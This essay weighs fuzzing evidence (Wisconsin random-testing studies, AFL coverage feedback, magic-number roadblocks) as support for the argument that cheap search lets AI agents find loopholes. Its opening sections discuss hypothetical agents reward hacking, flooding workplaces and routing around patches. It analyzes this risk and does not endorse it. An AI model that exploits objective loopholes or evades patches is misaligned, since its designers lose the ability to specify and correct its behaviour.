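# Fuzzing and Random Testing as Evidence That Cheap Search Finds Edge Cases

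## The dispute over bounded search and the argument from fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on many automatically generated inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. Garus, Lincke and Hirschfeld, in *Fuzzing as Editor Feedback*, describe it as a technique that synthesizes inputs to find bugs in security-critical software. The simplest version takes about a dozen lines of code. Course slides from the University of Virginia show a loop that scrambles a random number of bytes in an image file, runs an image-reading program on the result, reports the file if the program crashes, and starts again. The tester doesn't need to know the image format or how the program works inside. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) contrasts this brute-force method with recent AI models, which can look for the same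 bugs by reading the code and reasoning about it. Although fuzzing is crude, testers have used it for over thirty years to find faults in most kinds of software.

Some writers on AI risk fear that an AI with a stated goal will reach it by an extreme route that nobody intended. A natural reply is that real AI systems search too little to find such routes. The record of fuzzing may weaken this reply. A fuzzer also searches weakly, yet it regularly finds edge cases, which are inputs that the rules allow and on which a system departs from what its designers intended. If cheap search (search that uses modest computation and little or no understanding of the system) works this well on software, perhaps it would work as well inside an AI agent that is choosing what to do.

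### Extreme solutions and failed patches

The fear usually takes the form of a hypothesis that the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in *Edge instantiation*, a 2016 article for the reference site Arbital. He proposed that for most goals people could write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at a strange extreme of the possibilities.

Yudkowsky's first example starts from a suggestion by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, that AIs should have the goal of making humans smile, learned from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would end up filling the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces. An AI that turns a mass M of matter into faces of mass m gets M/m faces, so it gets more by making each face smaller, down to the smallest size that still counts as a smile. The goal doesn't constrain size, so maximizing the number of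 faces pushes size to an extreme. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

The other example is based on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Someone who wants about four buckets of water in a cauldron tells an artificial agent to fill it. Suppose the agent's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, rises with the amount of water in contact with the cauldron's interior. Then 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the agent floods the workplace. The owner responds by forbidding the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent stays within that limit while building other machines. Those machines build more machines and flood the workplace again.

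The failed patch is an instance of a general pattern described in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. An agent with utility function U settles on its best attainable option, X, which people find undesirable, so they add a penalty P meant to cover whatever was wrong with X. The best option under the new function is then often X′, a close variant of X that just escapes P. In the article's example, an AI with the goal of human happiness plans to give people heroin. After a ban, it turns to cocaine, then to paying humans to administer the heroin, and then to an advertising campaign for heroin. According to the article, the pattern requires an agent whose search can find X′ once X is blocked, and a domain too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of X. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check the other eight squares.

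Capping the score does not obviously help either. If the cauldron agent gets 1 point for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, it can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building spare machines in case one breaks. If it instead accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, flooding the room still qualifies. The agent could then choose the flood over four buckets if just one stage of its thinking ranked plans by some other measure. Yudkowsky's example is a component designed to save disk space.

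### The bounded-search objection

All of these stories are about the maximum, or about some stage that maximizes. The bounded-search objection is that an agent may never get near the maximum. The agent's option space, the set of actions or plans it could choose in a situation, is enormous, and it has limited time and computing power, so it will examine only a small part of that space and probably settle on something ordinary.

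Grace (2022) gives a version of it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. She points out that maximizing a utility function is computationally intractable, so every physical system that pursues goals is at best a "pseudo-agent". Such systems form a spectrum that starts with the thermostat. Toward the weak end, she imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. Its movements don't come from optimizing for tidiness, so there is no reason to expect it to find "new and strange routes" to a tidy house. She adds that if strong maximizers do damage whenever their goals are slightly off, buyers have a reason to prefer something weaker.

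A cautious defender of the objection might not rely too heavily on the house-tidier, because that machine is safe for a different reason. It does not search for ways to tidy at all. An agent that searches but stops early is a harder case. Grace also concedes that humans, who may not sit very far along her spectrum, already look enough like maximizers to be alarming. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that her objections as a group either have answers in existing work or no longer apply to a slightly different version of the case for risk.

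Yudkowsky grants part of the objection in his article, which calls edge instantiation "much less severe for nonadvanced agents than advanced agents". But he warns that a weak agent may behave well because it can reach only normal-looking options, and simple patches may then seem to fix whatever goes wrong. Once the agent's search widens, it can reach extreme options too. Both sides therefore accept that the strength of the search matters, but they disagree about how much search it takes to reach the extremes.

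A toy calculation makes the disagreement more exact. Call an edge case in an AI's objective a loophole if it scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Let an agent draw n options at random and take the highest-scoring one, and suppose that loopholes make up a share p of the option space and outscore every honest option. The agent avoids a loophole only if all n draws miss, so the chance that it picks one is

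1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in a thousand, ten draws give about a 1% chance, a thousand draws give 63%, and five thousand give more than 99%. With p at one in a billion, five thousand draws give about five chances in a million. The risk depends on the product np. When np is well below 1, the agent is nearly safe, and when it is 5, the agent is nearly certain to go wrong. The bounded-search objection assumes that np stays small for real agents. Real agents do not draw at random, and a search that leans toward familiar plans or high scores can change the odds a great deal in either direction. Testing the assumption still requires some estimate of p, which a more vivid description of the maximum does not provide. Software is relevant because people have spent decades finding out how often a search that uses little compute finds an edge case there.

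### The argument in four premises

The argument from fuzzing runs as follows.

1. In complex systems, edge cases are common enough for cheap search to find.
2. An AI agent's option space, judged against its stated objective, is such a system.
3. The agent's search, in training or in use, is at least as strong as cheap search.
4. When the agent finds a loophole, it takes it.

If all four hold, modest search does not keep an agent clear of edge cases.

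This form of the argument combines points from several writers. The closest published statement is a remark in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on Gwern.net about how hackers think. The essay groups "cats engaged in fuzz testing" with evolutionary AI as "atheoretical" optimizers, which start out dumb but in the long run are good at finding unreasonable inputs and reward hacks (loopholes that let an AI score well on its training signal or test). According to the essay, they are good at this because they have no theory of how the system is supposed to work and so cannot trust one too much. The remark covers most of the argument, but "in the long run" leaves open how little search is enough.

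*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) links software to AI objectives more directly. It argues that just as bugs become more likely as a program grows more complex, a viable hack on an agent's reward function becomes more likely as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex. The comparison is plausible, but it is an analogy and doesn't give the rate at which the probability rises.

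The claim that an AI's options resemble buggy software (premise 2) has two rather different sources. One is Bruce Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center that treats any body of rules as a kind of code. The tax code, for example, takes in a year's financial information and puts out an amount owed. It has bugs, some of them exploitable, and accountants make a living by looking for them. Schneier expects AI objectives to have exploitable bugs too, because no one can write down every caveat to a goal.

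The other source is a mathematical paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. An agent's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each combination of state and action, weighted by how often the agent visits it. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts, and if two directions differ, some change of behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies (rules that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. Loopholes in this sense therefore almost always exist, but the theorem does not show that five thousand draws, or even five billion, would find one.

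The best support for premise 3, about the strength of the agent's search, comes from training. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which simulated evolution exploited bugs in researchers' simulators, which happened often enough that the paper describes unintended debugging as a side benefit. For agents in use, the strength of the search depends largely on the design. A participant in the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* describes an agent in which one network proposes actions, another predicts their results, and a third scores those results. The agent then takes the action with the best score. This is a generate-and-test loop like a fuzzer's, but with better guesses. Grace's rule-following house-tidier has no such loop, so premise 3 fails for it in use, although the process that produced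 its rules may well have involved search.

Premise 4 needs its own defence because an agent could find a loophole without taking it. Schneier's defence is that "Any good AI system will naturally find hacks". If a loophole leads to a solution that the rules count as acceptable, the stated goal gives no reason to reject it. A participant in the same online discussion raises a serious objection. Suppose an agent wants diamonds, but its learned concept of a diamond is flawed and would also include certain fakes, called "liemonds". The participant argues that the agent has no particular reason to look for this flaw, because training rewarded thoughts like studying geology and never rewarded the thought of finding a hole in its own concept of a diamond. The opponent answers that a planner built to find the highest score will exploit such flaws anyway, especially in environments it did not meet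 in training. The two do not settle the question, and the answer plausibly depends on the agent's design.

Evidence from software cannot help settle that dispute because it bears only on premise 1, the claim that search that takes little computation finds edge cases in complex systems. A fuzzer that crashes a Unix program with random characters does not prefer the crash to a normal run; the tester is the one interested in it. Someone could accept all the testing evidence, however strong, and still deny that an agent's options are like a program's inputs, that the agent searches them, or that it would act on what it found.

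### What "rare" can mean

Premise 1 also has a trap in it, because people call edge cases rare in three senses that come apart.

An edge case can be rare in the sense that it makes up *a small share of inputs*. This share corresponds to p in the calculation above. In testing, p is called the failure rate, the probability that one input drawn by a given search triggers a given fault. A search may still be likely to find a fault when p is small. If p is one in a million, a fuzzer that tries ten million random inputs per run misses the fault in about one of every 22,000 runs.

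Edge cases can also be rare in the sense of being few in number. Security researchers have long argued about whether vulnerabilities are rare in this sense, because the answer determines whether finding and fixing them does any good. Schneier on Security's *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* argued that every repair makes software noticeably safer if vulnerabilities are sparse, but that attackers will just use others if they are plentiful. Schneier thought that they seemed to be plentiful. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) answered that it depends on which software is counted. Faults are few and repairs help in a heavily studied project such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but there are always more to find across all the software in the world, which changes fast and mostly gets no such attention.

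"Rare" can also mean that a fault takes a lot of effort to find, even with the best available search. A 2026 essay, *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, argues that critical vulnerabilities have remained abundant while discovery was slow, because discovery took labour and there was far more code than people could examine. Fuzzing only partly relieved the shortage. Somebody has to set up a fuzzer for each program, much critical code gets little coverage, and network protocols are, according to the essay, basically out of a fuzzer's reach. AI models that read source code have since found thousands of vulnerabilities in such places. According to the essay, many of these were simple to spot for anyone who happened to be reading the right lines. The faults had been numerous all along, and were easy to find by reading the code but hard to find by fuzzing.

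The argument from fuzzing depends on edge cases being easy to find, whatever share of the inputs they make up. How easy they are to find depends on the particular search. An agent that compares three plans before it acts tries only three, while the training run that shaped it may have scored millions of attempts.

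## How often purely random input breaks programs

Blind random testing, in which no input depends on the results of earlier ones, takes the least effort of any search a tester can run. Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison has been measuring how well it works since 1988, with much the same tools throughout. The work began on a stormy night, according to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a chapter of a textbook that Miller co-wrote. He was connected to his office computer by telephone, and noise on the line from the storm added stray characters to his commands. Some of these characters crashed standard Unix programs. Miller then had his graduate students find out how common such crashes were.

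### The generator, the program and the check

The generator, a small program called fuzz, writes a stream of random characters. The tester chooses the stream's length, whether it includes control characters and the zero byte, and a seed that lets anyone reproduce it. On Unix, the command "fuzz 100000 | eqn" runs a complete test of eqn, which typesets equations, by sending it up to 100,000 random characters. Screen editors and similar programs need a terminal, so a second tool imitates one.

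When the program stops, a script looks for a core file, the memory dump that Unix writes after a crash, and saves any it finds together with the input. A program that keeps running without making progress counts as hung, and anything else is a pass. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* points out that a program can pass without responding sensibly, and may even quietly exit. The failure counts are conservative because a program that prints nonsense still passes.

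### Thirty-eight years of results

In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989; published in a journal in 1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So tested 88 utilities with random input on versions of Unix from several vendors. On each of the six versions they tested broadly, 24% to 33% of the utilities crashed or hung. The failures included vi and emacs, the two most popular screen editors. IBM's version had gone through commercial product testing, but 12 of its 49 utilities still failed.

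Five years later, in *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) found that the three systems they could compare had improved noticeably but still failed often. Hewlett-Packard's failure rate fell from 33% to 18%, Sun's from 29% to 23% and IBM's from 24% to 20%. About 40% of the bugs from the first study remained in the same form, although people had downloaded over 2,000 copies of the tools and bug reports. The free GNU and Linux utilities failed much less often than the commercial ones. The team also sent random data to network services and to the X server, which manages windows on a Unix screen, but could not crash any of them.

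By 2006, command-line programs seemed fairly robust to random input. In *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, Miller, Cooksey and Moore made only 10 of 135 fail. But 22 of 30 graphical applications crashed or hung when the team sent them random but valid key presses and mouse clicks.

| Study | Programs | Random input | Share that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|---|
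| 1990 | 49–85 utilities on each of six Unix systems | Characters | 24–33% |
| 1995 | 47–80 utilities on each of nine platforms | Characters | 15–43% commercial, 9% Linux, 6% GNU |
| 1995 | 38 X Window applications | Valid keyboard and mouse events | 26% |
| 2000 | Windows applications | Valid keyboard and mouse events | At least 45% |
| 2006 | 135 Mac command-line utilities | Characters | 7% |
| 2006 | 30 Mac graphical applications | Valid keyboard and mouse events | 73% |
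| 2018 | 81 Linux utilities | The 1995 input files | 2% |
| 2020 | 74–78 utilities on each of three systems | Characters, in much larger files | 12% Linux, 16% Mac, 19% FreeBSD |

The 2018 figure comes from outside Wisconsin, from a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits. *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) describes a rerun with the original tools and data. On the then-newest Ubuntu Linux, only two programs failed, a Fortran translator that crashed and a spelling checker that hung. But Miller, Zhang and Heymann's *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021) reported that 9 of 74 Linux utilities had failed in their 2020 tests, about five times the 2018 rate.

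Part of the gap comes from differences in the tests. The old files held at most about 100,000 characters, while the new ones held up to 100 million, and three of the nine Linux failures needed more than a million. Without those three, the rate would be 8%. The 2020 scripts also switched command-line options on and off at random, and the two lists of programs differed. It may also matter that the 1995 files had been public for over two decades, giving maintainers plenty of time to fix the bugs those files exposed. The failure rate depends on both the programs and the inputs tested, so it can rise without the software getting worse.

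Purely random input still breaks programs. The group's newest study, *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), tested ten Linux utilities and versions of the same utilities that an AI system had written from the manuals. It used the classic blind testing tools and AFL++, a modern fuzzer with coverage feedback (it keeps and mutates inputs that make the program run new code). Together they exposed 24 distinct failures, 19 of them in the human-written programs. Blind testing found 11 of the 24, including seven that AFL++ missed, although three of those seven were in a program that the AFL++ set-up could not run. Five of the ten human-written utilities failed on blind random input alone.

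### The mistakes behind the crashes

Most of these failures came from ordinary coding errors, and the most common was running past the end of an array. For example, a loop in cb, a utility that tidies C source code, copies characters into a 200-character array until it meets a particular closing character, without checking whether the array is full. In normal source code, the closing character presumably turns up well before then. If the input is random bytes, with all 256 values equally likely, the chance that the loop overruns the array once it has started is the chance that the next 200 bytes don't include the closing character, which is (255/256)²⁰⁰, or about 46%.

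Other errors were just as easy to trigger. The ftp and telnet programs used gets(), a library function that reads a line of text with no limit on its length. The Internet worm of 1988 entered computers through the same function. The equation formatter eqn treated characters as signed numbers, so bytes above 127, which make up half of all random bytes, became negative and could send a table lookup outside the table. The debugger adb hung if its input ended in the middle of a line. In each case the programmer had made an assumption that is true of nearly all normal files but false of many random ones.

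By 2020, Miller and colleagues no longer found failures caused by signed characters or dangerous input functions like gets(), but array and pointer errors were still common. One overrun in ctags, a utility that indexes source code, appeared to date from 1994. The team also found more failures in loops that had grown so complicated that odd input could leave them stuck. Of 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, none crashed, but three hung.

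### The chance of hitting a fault in n tries

The shares in the table count programs. They do not directly give p, the failure rate of a single fault. The link between the two is the number of tries. The formula for an agent that draws options at random works for a fuzzer too: if the inputs are independent, the chance that at least one of n triggers the fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np) when p is small.

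Independence is a fair assumption for blind testing as long as each run starts the program afresh.

Suppose a fuzzer makes 1,000 runs a second. In a day it makes 86,400 × 1,000 = 8.64 × 10⁷ runs.

| Failure rate p | Expected hits in a day (np) | Chance of at least one hit in a day | Time needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 86.4 | Near certainty | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.864 | 58% | 3.5 days |
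| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00864 | 0.9% | 11 months |

The last column follows from the rule that a 95% chance of triggering a fault takes about 3/p tries, where p is the chance that a single input triggers it. A fuzzer can therefore easily find a fault that one input in a million triggers, though that is very rare by everyday standards. Months of testing will usually miss a fault ten thousand times rarer.

The Wisconsin studies used far fewer runs than this. In 2006 the team gave the command-line programs 24 random files. A fault needs a failure rate of about 3% to have an even chance of showing up in 24 tries. The studies therefore show that many programs contained at least one fault that random files trigger very easily, but they provide little evidence about faults with failure rates of 10⁻⁶ or below. The length of the files helps explain the high failure rates, because a short trigger has up to 100,000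 places to appear in a file of 100,000 characters.

### Why a few conditions are usually enough

Random input can trigger failures even in software with an enormous number of possible inputs, because most failures depend on only a small part of the input. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. If a failure required one exact combination of all 20, a random test would trigger it with probability 10⁻²⁰. If it required particular values of just two inputs, the probability would be 1 in 100 however many other inputs the device had, because those could take any value.

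Kuhn and colleagues counted how many conditions had to combine to cause real failures. A microwave oven failure that occurs when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes involves two conditions. They studied 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier counts for other software. Testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls, and none of those failures needed more than four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions accounted for more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six. NIST, the US standards agency that employs Kuhn, has since extended the claim to thousands of failure reports. Its *Our Research Program* reports that all, or nearly all, of the failures involved at most six variables.

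In the 20-input device, a fault that needs six particular values has p = 10⁻⁶, and the fuzzer above would probably find it within an hour. A fault that needs four has p = 10⁻⁴, and about 30,000 random tests give a 95% chance of finding it. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that a designed set of about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four values. The designed set is better because it is sure to include the bad combination, but its advantage over random testing is surprisingly small.

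In the first Wisconsin study, random testing produced the string "!o%8f", which crashed one version of csh, a Unix command shell. In csh, an exclamation mark repeats an earlier command, so the shell searched its history for one beginning with "o%8f". When it found none, it put those characters into an error message and passed the message to a printing function, which treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number that had never been supplied. The fault needs only a failed history search whose text contains a suitable formatting code. Many other strings would meet both conditions, so random testing could find the fault without producing those exact five characters, which would be very unlikely to appear at any one place in a random file.

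The interaction counts come from failures that somebody had already noticed and written up. A fault that needed ten conditions at once would seldom get into such a database, so the counts are stronger evidence that many faults need few conditions than that nearly all do. Missing details also weaken the evidence, since only 109 of 342 medical recalls had enough information to use.

Conditions also differ in how easily random input meets them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that appears when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. Many values satisfy the second condition. If a condition instead requires a 32-bit field to hold one exact number, a random value has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of meeting it. Kuhn and colleagues handle large ranges by grouping values that the program should treat alike, but a blind fuzzer has no such groups.

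### Where random bytes stop working

Programs often impose exact requirements at the point where they first read their input. *Cloud Penetration Testing* (2013) gives the example of a checksum, a number that the sender computes from the rest of the data so that the receiver can detect corruption. Random data almost never carries the right checksum, so the program rejects it at once. If the checksum is four bytes long, a day of testing at 1,000 runs a second has only about a 2% chance of getting an input past the check, and that input would still have to trigger a fault further in. Each additional byte that must match makes a random match 256 times less likely, so with eight bytes the average wait at the same rate is nearly 600 million years.

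The Wisconsin group ran into this barrier in 1995, when it tested applications for the X Window system, which exchange messages with the X server in a fixed format. The team tried four kinds of input:

- completely random bytes;
- real messages with parts inserted, deleted or changed;
- events of the right size and a valid type, but with random contents;
- fully legal events, such as a mouse click inside an existing window.

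With a mixture of all four, 22 of 38 applications crashed or hung. The study's results list none of those 22 failures as caused by the completely random bytes. Looking back in the 2020 study, Miller and colleagues explained that most of the unstructured input had never got past the code that processes the message format. More valid input reached deeper into the programs and exposed more bugs.

This makes the clean results for network services and X servers harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues took them as good news about reliability, with some justification, since two network services they had crashed in informal tests a few years earlier no longer crashed in 1995. But the network services received only random data, much of which they may have rejected at the first check. The X server received random bytes and garbled messages, but not the better-formed events that had caused so much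 trouble for the applications.

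## How coverage feedback turns improbable inputs into reachable ones

A blind fuzzer discards every input that doesn't cause a crash, even the one random file in a million that gets past a program's first check. With coverage feedback, the fuzzer keeps that file because it ran new code, then builds later inputs from it.

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), by the security researcher Michal Zalewski, made this method popular. Its successor, AFL++, is the fuzzer in the latest Wisconsin study. Another widely used tool, libFuzzer, comes with the Clang compiler and runs the same kind of loop on a single function inside a program.

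### The loop

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, give the loop in pseudocode. Slightly simplified, it runs:

```
queue = starting inputs
repeat until time runs out:
    parent = an input chosen from queue
    repeat many times:
        child = parent with random changes
        run the program on child and record which branches ran
        if the program crashed:
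            save child as a failure
        else if child ran any branch for the first time:
            add child to queue
```

To record the branches, the compiler adds a few instructions wherever the program can jump from one block of code to another. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which describes the original AFL, these instructions count each move between two blocks. The fuzzer can therefore distinguish a run that goes A, B, C, D, E from one that goes A, B, D, C, E, although both execute the same five blocks. It groups repeat counts into coarse ranges: once, twice, three times, 4–7, 8–15 and so on up to 128 or more. It therefore treats a block that runs twice instead of once as new behavior but ignores the difference between 47 and 48 rounds of a loop.

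AFL makes crude changes to its inputs. It flips bits, adds small integers, inserts values such as 0 or the largest integer, deletes and inserts data, and splices saved files together. It generally doesn't try to work out why a change had the effect it did, and all the guidance comes from choosing which inputs to keep.

The same document compares several kinds of guidance on GNU patch, a program that applies the edits listed in a "diff" file. Each session began with a dummy text file that was not a diff.

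| What the fuzzer used to decide which inputs to keep | Moves between blocks reached | Best input it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the starting file) | 163 | – |
| Nothing (blind, one round) | 205 | First 2 bytes of a diff |
| Nothing (blind, about as many rounds as the guided sessions) | 265 | First 4 bytes of a diff |
| New blocks | 1,130 | An almost valid diff |
| New moves between blocks | 2,070 | A diff with one edit section |
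| New moves and new repeat counts (AFL) | 2,597 | A diff with four edit sections |

The longer blind session added 102 moves to those the starting file had reached, and AFL's full feedback added 2,434, about 24 times as many. The gap was much smaller in another test, which started from a valid diff and used only simple, fixed changes: blind fuzzing added 692 moves and AFL's feedback added 1,323. A valid file probably supplies much of what the fuzzer would otherwise have to find through feedback, although the two tests also used different mutations. These results come from AFL's own documentation and cover one program, so the ratios may not hold elsewhere.

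### Four bytes, checked one at a time

A small example shows where the gain comes from. In a talk for Never Work in Theory, a series on software research, Marcel Böhme used a program that crashes only on the four characters "bad!" and checks them in order:

```
if input[0] == 'b':
    if input[1] == 'a':
        if input[2] == 'd':
            if input[3] == '!':
                crash
```

Each character is one byte, with 256 possible values. A blind fuzzer that draws all four bytes at random needs 256⁴ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ tries on average to succeed.

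A fuzzer with coverage feedback might start from one input with all four bytes wrong. On each try, it picks a saved input uniformly at random and replaces one randomly chosen byte with a random value. To make progress, it must choose the right position (1 chance in 4) and the right value (1 in 256), a combined chance of 1 in 1,024.

1. At the start the queue holds one input. The fuzzer needs 1,024 tries on average to get the "b". That input runs the second check for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps it.
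2. The queue now holds two inputs, and only the newer one can lead to "ba" with a single change. The fuzzer picks it half the time, so this step takes 2 × 1,024 tries.
3. With three saved inputs, getting to "bad" takes 3 × 1,024 tries.
4. With four, the final "!" takes 4 × 1,024 tries, and the program crashes.

The expected total is 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240 tries, about 420,000 times fewer than with blind search. At 1,000 runs a second, the search takes about ten seconds instead of 50 days.

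The advantage grows quickly with the length of the word. For k bytes checked one at a time, blind search needs 256ᵏ tries and this loop needs 256k × (1 + 2 + … + k). With eight bytes, the loop needs 73,728 tries, which take 74 seconds at the same speed, while blind search would take nearly 600 million years.

Recording coverage slows each run, but the slowdown rarely matters. Böhme's machine generated 4 billion blind inputs in 6.3 seconds and completed the 10,000 guided ones in 150 microseconds. By those figures, each guided input took about ten times as long, but the guided search finished about 40,000 times sooner. LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation has a similar example with the three characters "HI!". In its sample log, the fuzzer reaches new code at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 before the crash. Blind search would need about 17 million three-byte inputs.

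The fuzzer spends more than half of the 10,240 tries on older inputs that can't lead any further. One that always picked the newest input would need only 4,096. In a real program the newest input is often a dead end, so it is harder to choose which input to mutate. Böhme and colleagues illustrate this with libpng, a library that reads PNG images. A mutated copy of a valid image might have a 90% chance of reaching the code that rejects bad files, and a mutated copy of an invalid one a 99.999% chance. Their modified version of AFL, AFLFast, spends more of its tries on saved inputs that take rarely used paths. In 24-hour tests it found six previously unreported vulnerabilities seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL did not find.

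### The same four bytes in a single test

Suppose the programmer instead reads the four bytes as one number and compares it with the target all at once:

```
if word == 0x62616421:      # the bytes of "bad!"
    crash
```

The input "bad?" now takes the same branch as "zzzz", so the fuzzer discards it and the queue never grows beyond the starting input. If the fuzzer still replaces only one byte per try, it can never reach "bad!" from a start with all four bytes wrong. If it may replace all four at once, it needs 4.3 × 10⁹ tries on average, the same number as blind search, and it also spends time recording coverage that doesn't help the search.

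The two programs crash on the same single input out of 4.3 billion and differ only in whether the fuzzer can see partial success. Suppose a rare event takes several steps with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₖ. A blind search must get every step right in the same try, so it needs 1/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ) tries on average. If each step runs new code, a fuzzer can save its progress and take the steps one by one. It then needs roughly 1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/qₖ tries, plus those it wastes on older inputs. Feedback therefore helps when each step is visible and none is too rare. A single step with a probability of one in 4.3 billion would still take about 4.3 billion tries.

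Coverage feedback changes how to read the failure rate p, because the tries are no longer independent. Each saved input changes the odds for later ones. Once the queue holds an input beginning with "bad", each try has a 1 in 4,096 chance of causing a crash. Anyone who argues that an AI agent won't find loopholes because they make up a tiny share of its options would also have to show that no steps the agent can detect lead to them.

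### A JPEG image from the word "hello"

Zalewski showed how far such steps can lead in a blog post, *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave AFL a text file containing only "hello" as the starting input for djpeg, a utility that decodes JPEG images. AFL had no sample images and no information about the format.

The utility rejected "hello" at once, because a JPEG file has to begin with the bytes 0xff and 0xd8. Within about a millisecond, AFL tried a version whose first byte was 0xff. The utility still rejected the file but took a slightly different path through the code, so AFL kept it. Starting from that file, AFL soon found 0xd8 for the second byte. The error message changed to one about a premature end of file, which meant the utility now accepted the header.

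Over several hundred generations of saved inputs, AFL built up the tables and markers that a JPEG file needs. After about six hours on an eight-core computer and several hundred million runs, it produced a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. It then used that image as a starting point and quickly generated a variety of others.

Zalewski wrote that a traditional fuzzer would have essentially no chance of doing this, because dozens of random changes would all have to be right at once. The demonstration was not about finding bugs, and djpeg suited the method because it checks much of the format in small steps. Still, Zalewski reported similar results with other programs, for which AFL generated inputs such as GIF images and valid bash scripts. He expected AFL to be much less successful at generating PNG images or non-trivial web pages, and he gave the comparison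 of an input with a long password in a single operation as an example of a check AFL could not get past.

### Where the loop stalls

Fuzzing researchers call such obstacles roadblocks. According to *WEIZZ* (2019), the two most common are magic numbers (exact constants that often appear in file headers) and checksums.

Exact constants are easier to match if the comparison is split into smaller ones. A 2016 post to AFL's mailing list, *Make AFL-fuzzing wide constants more viable with another llvm pass*, proposed having the compiler do this. The program behaves as before, but partial matches now run new code. For a 32-bit constant, this improves the odds from 1 in 2³² to 1 in 4 × 2⁸, the same 1 in 1,024 as each step of the "bad!" program. Three weeks later, another post, *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*, announced a working tool that split comparisons this way.

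libFuzzer can get a similar signal without rewriting the comparison. In an optional mode, it counts how many bits differ between the two values and treats a count it hasn't seen before as new coverage. LLVM warns that this can make runs up to twice as slow and the collection of saved inputs several times larger.

A more direct method is to read the constant out of the running program. When the program compares part of the input with a fixed value, the fuzzer copies that value into the input at the matching place. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) describes how AFL++ adopted this technique from an earlier fuzzer, REDQUEEN. The technique takes little computation when input bytes reach the comparison mostly unchanged, but it can waste time. *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole* (2024) found that in 24-hour tests of REDQUEEN on one program, readelf, the technique took 21 hours and accounted for only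 21.5% of the branches explored.

Testers can also supply knowledge of the format through a dictionary, a list of byte sequences for the fuzzer to insert. Zalewski's *AFL dictionary for JPEG images* lists the text "JFIF" and the two-byte codes that mark sections of the file. If a dictionary of 100 entries contains "bad!", a fuzzer that inserts a random entry at the right place passes the single four-byte test once in 100 tries on average. Coverage feedback can then show which combinations of entries the program accepts. According to AFL++, this lets the fuzzer rapidly reconstruct much of the grammar of languages such as JavaScript and SQL.

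Some fuzzers go further and use a full grammar. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe fuzzers that generate valid inputs directly from a grammar, and others that break a sample into its grammatical parts and change those. Both kinds are designed to produce inputs that pass the early checks. However, someone has to write the grammar, and Groce, van Tonder and colleagues, in *Making No-Fuss Compiler Fuzzing Effective*, point out that using one can hide bugs that only ungrammatical input triggers. Random bytes may therefore find some edge cases that a grammar-based fuzzer misses.

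Symbolic execution calculates inputs instead of guessing them. It treats the input as a set of unknowns, collects the conditions along a path through the program, and uses a constraint solver to find values that satisfy them. The "bad!" program has only five paths, and Böhme estimated that trying them in random order would take about three inputs. But each input takes far more work to produce, and large programs have enormous numbers of paths. When Böhme and colleagues compared AFLFast with the symbolic tool KLEE on KLEE's own benchmark programs, KLEE found six of nine known errors faster, but AFLFast found five new bugs that KLEE missed. Some fuzzers combine the methods. Driller, for example, uses symbolic execution to work out magic values, and *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) includes it in a survey of remedies.

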